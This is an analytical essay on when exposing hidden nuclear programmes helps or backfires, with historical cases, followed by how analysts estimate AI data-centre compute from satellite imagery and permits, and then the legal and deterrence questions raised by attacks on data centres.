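Exposure can also lead countries that have kept to the rules to break them. Carnegie and Carson give two reasons in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*. A government that learns how many others are cheating may expect less disgrace if it cheats too, and one that learns of a neighbour's bomb may want its own for protection.

Their model has a state that may cheat, an enforcer that can see whether it does, and a third state that can't. The enforcer should publish if publicity will stop the cheating, or if the third state would obey the rules regardless. It should keep quiet only if the cheating will continue and the third state would copy it.

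But the enforcer's silence keeps a neighbour from arming only while the neighbour thinks the suspected country is probably not building a bomb. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 states, 60 would never cheat, 20 would cheat but stop when exposed, and 20 would cheat and never stop. The enforcer exposes only the states it can stop, so a country it says nothing about has a 20 in 80, or 25%, chance of secretly arming. A neighbour that would lose as much by arming needlessly as by failing to match a real bomb will arm only if that chance is above 50%, so here it will not. If the numbers were 40, 6 and 54, the chance would be 54 in 94, or 57%, and the neighbour would arm even though the enforcer had exposed nothing.

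Carnegie and Carson tested the theory on 13 nuclear programmes, using declassified American documents. The United States hid what it knew about five of them: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In each case American officials thought they could not stop the programme and feared that others would copy it, although Carnegie and Carson accept that there were other reasons for silence about Pakistan. The United States shared its evidence about the other eight, but sometimes only in private talks with other governments, so not all of them count as public exposures.

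By 1969 American officials believed that Israel had a bomb and would not give it up. They worried that Arab states would ask for Soviet nuclear protection or eventually build their own weapons, and that countries as far away as India, Japan and Sweden would lose faith in the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the weapons secret.

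The documents are good evidence of what officials feared, but not of whether they were right. The *New York Times* reported in 1970 that Washington assumed Israel had the bomb, and no Arab state has ever tested one. The officials may have exaggerated the danger, or an unconfirmed newspaper story may have been much less provocative than an official announcement, as some officials hoped.

### Giving the evidence to inspectors in confidence

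Carnegie and Carson propose that governments give their evidence to an international body in confidence. The body checks the evidence and publishes only its conclusions. It needs a reputation for impartiality and secure procedures, but its security doesn't have to be perfect. An official at one such organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expect a few countries known for hacking to get into some of its systems. The arrangement was still useful because it kept everyone else out.

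Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, collected data on the intelligence that governments gave the IAEA and compared it with the history of nuclear proliferation. After reforms made the agency better at protecting secrets, governments shared more intelligence with it and there were fewer nuclear violations.

The increase in sharing is consistent with better protection having reassured governments, but the fall in violations is harder to attribute to the reforms. The agency's largest reforms came after the 1991 Gulf War, just as the Cold War was ending. Carnegie and Carson themselves say that the end of the Cold War made it easier to assemble countries against a violator, so cheating might have fallen even without the reforms.

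The arrangement also gives more influence to countries with good intelligence services, since they decide which violations the inspectors hear about. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both spies and inspectors, but thinks that effective verification of arms control depends on it. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, complained that specialists had spent a decade quietly redesigning the IAEA's inspection system without explaining the changes to the agency's member states. A government accused on evidence it can't see has an obvious reason to call the inspectors biased, and other governments will find it hard to judge whether they are.

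### Natanz and the halt of 2003

In 1992, after press reports of undeclared nuclear sites, Iran let IAEA inspectors visit every place they chose, and they found nothing that contradicted peaceful use. Then in August 2002 an Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that the government was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, at higher concentrations, a bomb.

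*CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) describes how Iran came to suspend uranium enrichment in 2003. Iran could argue that it had not yet broken the rules at Natanz, because its agreement with the IAEA required it to declare a new plant only six months before bringing in nuclear material. But in March 2003 a private research institute in Washington published commercial satellite images of Natanz and identified two large underground halls for enriching uranium. In June the IAEA reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and the sites where the material was processed and stored. In September the agency gave Iran until the end of October to correct this. In October Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept more thorough inspections.

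In a National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007, American intelligence agencies said with high confidence that in autumn 2003 Iran had halted its work on designing a nuclear weapon and its secret work on uranium. They were also highly confident that it did so mainly because of the international scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of its undeclared nuclear work. Two of the bodies involved had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole weapons programme.

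The 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate on Iran is the strongest official statement that exposure stopped a weapons programme, but the intelligence agencies reached that conclusion late. A nearly final draft in June 2007 repeated their earlier judgment that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. New intelligence then persuaded them that the work had stopped almost four years before. They checked this information repeatedly because they worried that Iran had planted it. Senior officials were still repeating the estimate's main conclusion in early 2012. The published summary does not explain how the agencies knew why Iran stopped, and a government's reasons are usually harder to discover than its actions.

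Kissinger offered another explanation. The United States had occupied Afghanistan, on Iran's eastern border, and in March 2003 it invaded Iraq, on the western border, with the stated aim of removing weapons of mass destruction. Iran's leaders may have thought they could be next. Kissinger dated the halt to February 2003 and the estimate dated it to the autumn, but his explanation is at least as plausible with the later date, because American troops were already in Baghdad by then.

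We can't separate these explanations by timing, because the exposure of Natanz and the invasion both came before the halt, but Iran's later behaviour gives some evidence. If Iran had stopped only because it feared invasion, it should have restarted weapons work once the American army was struggling in Iraq. It resumed enrichment at Natanz in January 2006, but the agencies thought, with moderate confidence, that it had still not resumed weapons work by mid-2007. By then Iran had another reason to hold back, since the war had removed Saddam Hussein, who had attacked it in 1980.

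The exposure of Natanz and the invasion of Iraq probably reinforced each other. The United States and Europe would have had little to demand of Iran in 2003 if Natanz had stayed secret, and Iran might have found their demands easier to refuse if the United States had not invaded Iraq. If so, we should not expect exposure to have the same effect on a state with no American army on its border.

Publishing the 2007 estimate's finding that Iran had given in to pressure made that pressure harder to keep up. President Bush released the main findings partly because he expected them to leak. Iran's president called them a great victory, and European, Russian and Chinese interest in new sanctions faded. Most readers also missed a footnote explaining that the halt did not cover the administration's main worry, enrichment at declared sites such as Natanz.

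### Fordow

In the same estimate, the agencies predicted that if Iran enriched uranium for a bomb, it would probably do so at a secret site rather than at Natanz. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, and American officials said it had done so because it realised others had found out. Western intelligence services had been watching the site for some time without saying so publicly.

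The exposure of Natanz and the threats of military attack that followed can't be the only reason Iran was building underground. The halls at Natanz were underground too, and some of the digging at Fordow may have begun before the opposition group's announcement or very soon after it. Satellite pictures that the IAEA obtained showed construction at Fordow between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Iran said that threats of attack had made it want a protected site, and told the IAEA that it chose Fordow for enrichment only in 2007. If that is true, the exposure and the threats may have affected what Iran did with the tunnels.

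Iranian officials planned how to deceive inspectors. In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large collection of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. According to a monograph from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2019), a Washington think tank that favours harsh pressure on Iran, the collection includes minutes of meetings about concealment and "deception folders", which recorded what Iran had falsely told the IAEA so that officials would give the same story at every meeting. The documents don't show that exposure caused this policy of concealment.

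Iran kept the Fordow plant after it was exposed. It finished building the plant, admitted inspectors, and enriched uranium there until the 2015 nuclear agreement stopped it. It started again in 2019, after the United States left the agreement. But exposure meant the plant was no longer secret, and inspectors who visit regularly would probably notice if Iran started making uranium for a bomb there.

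Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and a third site in June 2025. By the end of that year the agency could no longer say where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was. The war that began in February 2026 gave Iran another reason not to reveal the location. From Iran's point of view, the inspectors had been visiting places that its enemies later bombed, which is the danger described in Coe and Vaynman's model.

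### India's test site

In late 1995, American analysts studying satellite photographs suspected that India was preparing a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, where it had carried out its only previous test in 1974. Declassified messages that Burr (2013) collected for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show how uncertain the analysts were, and one describes the evidence as "clear as mud". Cables that might have led to a buried device seemed to change shape from one picture to the next, perhaps only because the satellite's angle had changed.

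The State Department wanted to avoid any public statement. In mid-December Frank Wisner, the American ambassador, showed an aide to Prime Minister Narasimha Rao a satellite photograph of the site and warned that a test would backfire. Clark (2021) writes that the Indians demanded to know why the United States thought they were going to test. To answer convincingly, an ambassador has to reveal something about what his country's satellites can see.

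The story reached the *New York Times* on 15 December anyway. The Parliament of Australia's *Nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles on the subcontinent* (1999) attributes the American press reports to leaked intelligence, whereas Burr says the *Times* reporter followed a lead from an expert outside government. Soon afterwards, independent researchers Gupta and Pabian examined the claim in *Investigating the Allegations of Indian Nuclear Test Preparations in the Rajastan Desert* (1996), using commercial satellite photographs, press reports and published scientific papers.

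India did not test in 1995. The newspaper report *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (1998) says the CIA told Congress that India had probably held back to protect its foreign relations and attract investment. On that account, the American warning seems to have worked. But in January 1996 a State Department analyst concluded that Rao had probably let his scientists prepare for a test without ever meaning to approve one. Burr thinks this is what happened, in which case the photograph did not prevent a test.

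Atal Bihari Vajpayee, whose Hindu nationalist party wanted India to test, was less cautious. He authorised test preparations in 1996, during his brief first term as prime minister, but dropped them when he lost office. He returned to power in March 1998, and in April his scientists told him they could test within 30 days of a decision, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state*. India tested on 11 and 13 May, surprising American intelligence. Pakistan tested on 28 May.

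This time India had hidden its preparations. An Indian account in The Week (2018) explains that a satellite's passes over an area can be calculated, and that it was essential to minimise activity at the site. Diamond (1998), in *India able to evade satellites*, reported for the Associated Press that recent pictures had shown nothing unusual. As a result, none of the analysts responsible for India was on alert the night the first clear signs appeared.

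It is documented that Wisner showed the photograph in 1995 and that India concealed its work in 1998, but it is an inference that the photograph taught India what to conceal. Burr writes that India had learned from 1995 and from earlier episodes, but he relies on a book by the intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson. None of the documents Burr published is an Indian record of having learned this.

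The inference is plausible, because the photograph could have shown Indian engineers which cables, trucks or heaps of earth had given them away. But they already knew that American satellites watched Pokhran, and the *New York Times* reported it on 15 December. American mistakes also helped them, since analysts who expected a test might have looked at the pictures sooner. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory had doubted that India was technically ready, and Vajpayee had given a fairly clear hint in August 1996, when he asked Wisner what would happen if India began underground tests.

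Even if the 1995 warning helped India hide its preparations, it didn't cause the tests. India had lost its Soviet ally and was worried about China's growing power, and its new government had wanted to test for years. The warning's harm was that Washington lost its chance to object before the tests.

### A radar too large to hide

The exposure of a Soviet radar in Siberia ended much better for the United States. A 1972 treaty limited both countries' defences against ballistic missiles. To prevent either side from preparing a nationwide defence, it allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of a country, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of miles from the nearest border and facing across Siberia. The Reagan administration publicly called it a violation in January 1984. The Soviet government replied that the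 radar was for tracking objects in space.

The Soviet Union maintained this claim for more than five years, but its behaviour changed sooner. In September 1987 it let American congressmen walk around the unfinished radar building, and the next month it stopped construction. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet legislature that the radar broke the treaty. The Soviet Union then took it down.

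The United States had little to lose by publishing, because Moscow already knew that American satellites could photograph large buildings. The treaty also gave everyone a standard for judging the pictures, one that analysts lacked when they found China's silos. But publicity achieved nothing until Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West, came to power in 1985. The United States would not complete a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while the radar stood, so by 1989 Gorbachev had a practical reason to get rid of it. He could also blame his predecessors for building it.

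### Leverage, hiding and backing down

| Case | Outside leverage | Ease of hiding | Way to back down | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2003 | Strong, with American troops next door | Hard for Natanz, easier for design work | Could suspend work and keep a civilian programme | Suspended enrichment and, according to US intelligence, halted weapons work |
| Iran, 2009 | Moderate, mainly sanctions | Hard once others had found Fordow | Could call the plant civilian and admit inspectors | Kept the plant, under inspection |
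| India, 1995–98 | Moderate, mainly aid and investment | Easy for short preparations | Could say that it had never planned a test | No test in 1995, then hidden preparations and tests |
| Soviet radar, 1983–89 | Moderate, through arms talks | Practically impossible | New leaders could blame old ones | Admitted the violation and dismantled the radar |

With so few cases, the table can only suggest explanations. Whether a programme becomes more secret after exposure seems to depend mostly on how easy it is to hide. The Soviet Union could not disguise a radar that large, so it had to defend it or demolish it. India only had to hide a few weeks of work in the desert. Weapons design is even easier to hide, which is one reason to be less confident that Iran halted its weapons work in 2003 than that the Soviet radar is gone.

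Leverage also mattered, but it did not guarantee success. American officials expected a state to give in more readily if it depended on the United States for trade or military aid and its programme was at an early stage. In 1998, India had a mature programme and a government prepared to accept sanctions.

Publicity can also make it harder for a state to stop without humiliating itself. According to Carnegie and Carson, Brazil secretly agreed in 1975 to cancel its order for German plants that could have produced plutonium, in return for American arms and security guarantees. The agreement leaked to the American press, and Brazil withdrew from it. Because Wisner approached Rao's office privately, Rao could call off a test, if he was planning one, without admitting anything.

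*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that between 1991 and 2003 Iraqi leaders expected that admitting more about their past weapons would make sanctions relief less likely, though continued denial also kept sanctions in place. This gave them a reason to say little, in addition to the fears for Saddam's safety that led them to obstruct inspectors. Exposure is more likely to end a programme if the accusers have said what they will do once it stops and the accused believe them.

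### Keeping a rival's secret

A government may also keep a rival's secret because it fears what its own public would demand. In his work on covert intervention, Carson argues that rivals sometimes cooperate in this way to stop a war from growing. His best-known case is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft. The Soviet Union disguised its planes and kept them away from places where the Americans might capture a pilot. American intelligence heard the pilots speaking Russian on the radio, but the US government did not reveal this. Announcing that Soviet pilots were killing Americans could have led to demands for retaliation against the Soviet Union itself, which neither government wanted.

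Leaders on both sides already knew in 1951 that Soviet pilots were fighting in the Korean War, but a journalist who revealed it publicly might have helped to start a much larger war.

The argument for silence applies less well to a hidden weapons programme. The Soviet pilots were dangerous mainly because their presence could lead to something worse, whereas a secret bomb is dangerous in itself, and silence gives its owner more time to finish it. Silence also keeps voters and legislators from objecting to a risk their leaders have accepted for them. Silence makes most sense in a short crisis, or where the government has another way to stop the programme.

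### The programmes we don't know about

Historians can study only the hidden programmes that somebody eventually found. They know about India's concealment in 1998, for example, because it ended in a nuclear test. Missing the others makes exposure look more effective than it is, because a well-hidden programme looks like one that has ended. Suppose ten governments learn that outsiders have discovered their secret programmes, and four stop, three continue openly and three hide their programmes better. An observer will probably count seven successes instead of four.

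If Carnegie and Carson are right, the United States adds to this bias because it is more willing to expose a programme when it expects the violator to give in. The exposed programmes would therefore include many that were easier to stop. Some successes are probably missing from the record too, because when a government quietly gives up a programme after a private warning, neither it nor the government that warned it has any reason to tell anyone.

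A weapons programme can continue in secret for years after exposure appears to have stopped it, as South Africa's did. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that it had found what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. Under international pressure, South Africa abandoned the test and closed the site. It then built six bombs in secret. The world learned this for certain only in 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that his country had made the weapons and already dismantled them. Without his announcement, we might still count the 1977 exposure as a success.

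## What can outsiders reveal about an AI programme, and does that make it a target?

South Africa could build six bombs in secret partly because a small nuclear arsenal takes up little space. The most advanced AI models need much larger premises. Developers train and run them on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which supply processing power, or compute. The data centres that hold the chips are about as hard to hide as the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. Outsiders cannot see the chips, but the chips turn electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building.

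The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced an open database of large AI data centres, which draws on satellite images, permits and other public sources. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at the institute, explained that the database is meant to help because insiders have a lot of private data about AI that many people debating its future lack.

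### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's analysts usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post, and then look for it in satellite images. In one example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they had read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it, and matched them to a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

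A data centre can look much like a warehouse from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* distinguishes the two by looking for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators along the walls, and an electrical substation nearby. A big building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. The signs vary between countries. In China, for example, substations often sit inside a rectangular building with cables coming out of it.

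Permit applications can supply details that are unclear in a picture. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel, and the application may list the generators, the owner and the number of buildings planned. The generators' combined capacity is often close to the site's peak power demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup.

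The next step is to estimate power from the cooling equipment. The institute fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its size, and the number and width of its fans. The analysts then calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

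IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. The usual assumption is a PUE of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model predicted 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling from seven towers with two fans each, and the water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW. The match is impressive, but the institute knew the true cooling capacity at only two sites and had tuned the model partly on its reference data. Its own broader analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. If the estimate is 100 MW, there is therefore about an 80% chance that the true figure is between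 roughly 71 and 140 MW.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When the analysts mistook the cooling units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers.

Finally, the analysts divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the rest of the server and the network. If they don't know which chips a site uses, they infer the type from the chips its owner had recently acquired. They express the result in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance.

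### Stargate Abilene

The data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, shows how these steps fit together. Oracle owns the chips there. Builders began clearing land for the first two of the site's eight buildings at the end of May 2024. Close-up pictures later showed rows of rectangular cooling units with 24 fans each, which the analysts recognised as air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes a September 2025 image in which cars were neatly parked beside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2.

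Epoch AI has six estimates of the site's power, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW. Crusoe, the company developing the site, reported 103 MW of IT power per building, so the ratio of total power to IT power is 1.43, close to the standard assumption of 1.4. The analysts think Building 1 holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which works out to about 2 kW of IT power per chip, including its share of the other equipment. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the building has 127,000 H100 equivalents.

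| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100 equivalents | Main evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Satellite image and company announcement |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | State filing, consistent with images |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Images and an Oracle post |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's call with investors |
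| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Estimate from how long Building 3 took |

The images could not show when the chips were running. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, though fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. The analysts had expected them to be working by 1 April, but on 22 April Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, which is only two buildings' worth. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the analysts then moved the date to late May. It also records that they cut their estimate of the planned capacity at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio from 1.2 million H100 equivalents to 1.0 million, after an industry expert told them they had counted buildings not meant for AI.

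Much of the best evidence at Abilene came from companies that wanted investors to know about their progress. A government hiding a military AI project would not hold investor calls or post its permits online. Outsiders could still count its cooling units, but they would have fewer ways to catch their own mistakes. The narrow range at Abilene therefore probably makes the method look more precise than it would be against a secretive rival.

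### How much outsiders have found

When the hub opened in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, or around 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the coverage at 44% across 86 sites in September 2026. The latest estimate, for 6 November 2026, is 45%. Epoch AI now lists 99 sites, most of them in the United States, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts.

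The share that the hub covers is very uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the latest estimate runs from 30% to 78%. If analysts had found one million H100 equivalents in a rival country, and the worldwide coverage figure applied there, the rival's total would be about 2.2 million at 45% coverage, 1.3 million at 78% and 3.3 million at 30%. A government that plans for the worst case would prepare for 3.3 million. Of the data centres the hub misses, those below 100 MW are the hardest to add, because there are many of them and few attract any news coverage.

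The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images of two sites with what companies had said about them. The study's author had worked on the hub, so the study is not fully independent of it. Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it had also promised in 2024 that the site would be working by the third quarter of 2025, and it later postponed the first phase to December 2026.

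The other site was Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee. Local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After residents complained, xAI began dismantling the extra turbines, and a satellite image from that October shows 12. Exposure worked here because a permit set the limit and local authorities could enforce it. No such limit applies to how many chips China or the United States may install, and none applied to China's missile silos.

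The Federation also warns that satellite images are better for following construction at a known site than for finding unknown ones, partly because large data centres can look like many other industrial buildings. It partly disagrees with Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that it is difficult to work out from images the number and type of chips or the power they use. The Federation accepts that the images don't show the chips but thinks they support broad estimates of compute. For Colossus, the hub's cooling model gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

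### What stays hidden inside

A data centre that trains a new AI model could have the same roof, substation and cooling units as one that answers customers' questions with an old model. Water vapour above a cooling tower can suggest that a building is operating, but not what its computers are doing. Even the user's identity may be secret, because AI companies rent much of their compute from others.

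Images also don't show how good the developer's algorithms are. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute could produce equally capable models, without adding any buildings, if it discovered a training method that needed only a tenth as much. Photographs also can't show whether a model can write computer viruses, whether its developers have tested it properly, or whether thieves could copy it. A rival would most want to know these facts before deciding whether it was in danger.

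The standard measure of compute, H100 equivalents, can also mislead. Nvidia's H20 chip, designed for sale in China, has about a seventh of the H100's raw computing power. But it performs about as well on some of the work of running finished models, because it can move data to and from memory quickly (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*). The measure could therefore understate what a country with many H20s can do for its army or its customers.

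Outsiders can still learn something useful about a programme's future scale from its buildings. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, so a country with very little compute would have trouble competing through scale alone. Data centres also take time to build. Building 1 at Abilene went from land clearing to full operation in about 16 months, which would have given a rival more than a year's notice of its capacity, whereas a new algorithm can appear without that kind of warning.

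Outside information about Huawei's data centre near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia should reassure an American official who feared that China was secretly ahead in giant data centres, at least about this site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents, supported by 170 MW of IT power. Colossus 2, the largest site on the hub, has 1,475,000, or about 18 times as many.

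But an estimate of compute based on a site's power depends heavily on the type of chip. The analysts assumed that Huawei uses its own Ascend chips, which do less computation per watt, and they allowed for a report that only about 76% of racks in the area are full. If the same 170 MW fed Nvidia chips at Abilene's ratio of compute to power, the site would have about 210,000 H100 equivalents. An official who suspected smuggled chips could therefore infer 2.6 times as much compute from the same cooling towers.

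China could also train a model across several sites or use data centres abroad, since companies can rent many computers over the internet. Finding less compute than expected in one building might correct a false rumour about that building, but it can't rule out a powerful Chinese model. The picture reassures most if the rival is mainly worried about scale and analysts have searched widely enough to believe that nothing comparable exists elsewhere.

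### Why some Chinese sites have no names

Pilz and colleagues compiled an earlier dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, mainly from public announcements and existing lists. They estimate it covers 10–20% of the world's capacity. In their data, the United States has about 75% of the computing performance and China 15%.

Pilz and colleagues also suggest that exposure may have made Chinese supercomputer owners more secretive. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, the United States often responded to announcements of new Chinese supercomputers by sanctioning the companies and computing centres involved. Pilz and colleagues think this is probably why China began to publish less. In 2022, China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. American export controls on AI chips, introduced that October, gave owners another reason to keep quiet, especially if their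 chips were smuggled.

Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese systems in the public version of its older database and rounds their numbers to one significant figure, so a machine with 14,000 chips would appear as an unnamed one with 10,000. It also removes the links to its sources and keeps the full data private, though it may share them with trusted researchers. It says it did this to protect the sources and make owners less likely to remove information, after reports that coverage by American think tanks had made China less open. Epoch AI faces a version of Carnegie and Carson's disclosure dilemma, although the sources it protects are web pages that were once open to anyone.

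The damage to outside knowledge is hard to measure. Pilz and colleagues added fewer Chinese systems for 2021 and 2022, but the number rose again in 2024. They conclude that secrecy has not reduced their coverage, which stayed at 10–20% of a market research firm's estimate of total Chinese computing performance. Yet they found only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, so their conclusion depends a good deal on that one estimate. The sanctions also explain the secrecy better than publicity alone, since an owner who expects publicity to bring only prestige has little reason to avoid it.

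The newer hub names Huawei's site, shows it from above and dates each building. The difference may be that Huawei can't hide a cooling tower from a satellite as easily as it can delete a web page. That would be only part of the explanation, because the hub's page also relies on a local government announcement about one building, and officials could stop publishing such announcements.

### The attacks on Gulf data centres

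Three days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the IRGC launched explosive drones at Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. It was the first deliberate military attack on private companies' data centres, according to the American news site The Intercept. Amazon reported structural damage, power disruption, and water damage from firefighting. Cloud services failed across the region.

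Iranian state television said the purpose was to highlight "the role of these centers in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". It is unclear whether the buildings served military customers or whether the damage hindered American or Israeli forces. On 11 March the semi-official Tasnim news agency published a list of dozens of other sites in the region, including Microsoft and Google data centres, and called them "Enemy Technology Infrastructure" suitable for attack.

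No available evidence shows that Iran used public location data to choose or find the Amazon buildings. It could probably have found them without Epoch AI's data. Google publishes a directory of its own data centres, commercial websites map thousands of others, and Iran had a few satellites.

Detailed maps may be more useful to an attacker than addresses. The hub's annotated pictures mark substations, cooling equipment and backup generators, and a data centre can't run for long without power and cooling. Like MizarVision's labelled pictures of air bases, these could save an attacker some work, though a competent engineer could identify the same equipment in an unmarked image. Publishing estimates of a site's compute without the annotations would give most readers what they need, but it would make the estimates harder to check.

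Iran's stated reason for attacking the data centres concerned what they were used for, which is the hardest thing for outsiders to establish. Proof that a building served only shops and schools might have given Iran a reason to spare it, or at least made an attack more embarrassing. But if outsiders had shown that it processed military intelligence, they would have strengthened Iran's case for attacking it.

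### When an attack on a data centre is lawful

Under the laws of war, an attacker must presume that a building is civilian unless there is good reason to think otherwise. The attacker may strike the building only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and damaging it would bring a definite military advantage. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that whether a particular facility may be attacked depends on what it is doing at that moment.

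Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says that, under the dominant legal view, a data centre's contribution to military action can make the whole building a military objective. But the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt add that an attacker able to destroy only the part with the military servers would have to limit the strike to that part. Such a limited strike will often be impractical when software moves between machines, and even the cloud company may not know what a customer is running.

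The American military reportedly used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to speed up its air strikes on Iran. Anthropic had trained Claude partly on chips in an Amazon data centre in Indiana. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, said that past training there would not by itself make the building a lawful target. But it could become one, he said, if Anthropic were now using it to train the model for military operations, for instance by improving how it classifies objects. The hub lists a large Anthropic–Amazon site, but outsiders can't tell from it which model the chips are currently training.

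Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that militaries can increase the danger to civilians by putting their work on shared commercial computers. Some firms keep military work separate. Microsoft reserves certain data centres for the Pentagon and names the areas they are in, while Amazon has similar ones but keeps their locations secret. Separation helps a lawful attacker distinguish military from civilian sites, but it also makes the military sites more valuable targets. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined all the relevant treaties, so the law offers less protection in practice than on paper.

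### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the vulnerability of data centres, which we have so far treated as a danger, can also keep the peace. The paper is by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

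If one state tries to build a superintelligence before anybody else, its rivals have two reasons to stop the project early. The state may be able to dominate them if it succeeds, and they may suffer along with it if it loses control of the system. They could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. A state that expects this response should decide a bid for dominance is not worth making. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. They recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and making clear in advance how a confrontation would escalate.

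The argument resembles Debs and Monteiro's model, in which the threat of preventive war reliably keeps the peace only if a state can see its rival's decision to arm. Satellite images show a government its rival's data centres, but not whether the rival has decided to seek dominance.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips, power and buildings are imperfect signs of progress, so a government may miss an important advance or mistake ordinary work for a threat. False alarms could be common even if the signs were fairly good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 100 large AI projects are really bids for dominance. Nine of those ten look alarming from outside, but so do 18 of the 90 ordinary projects. A government that attacked every alarming project would be wrong two times out of three.

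Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, that deterrence can work without perfect observation, because a leader planning a bid for dominance only has to believe that rivals might discover it and act. *Superintelligence Strategy* also relies on spies and hackers inside AI companies, who could learn about algorithms and plans that satellites cannot photograph.

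The reply is strongest against the worry that a rival might miss a secret project, because even a 50% chance of losing a $30 billion data centre would make most governments hesitate. It is weaker against the worry about false alarms, because an ordinary developer faces the same uncertain threat but has no bid to give up to avoid it. Better intelligence would help with both problems, but spying can look like preparation for sabotage, since an intruder who can read a company's files may also be able to corrupt them.

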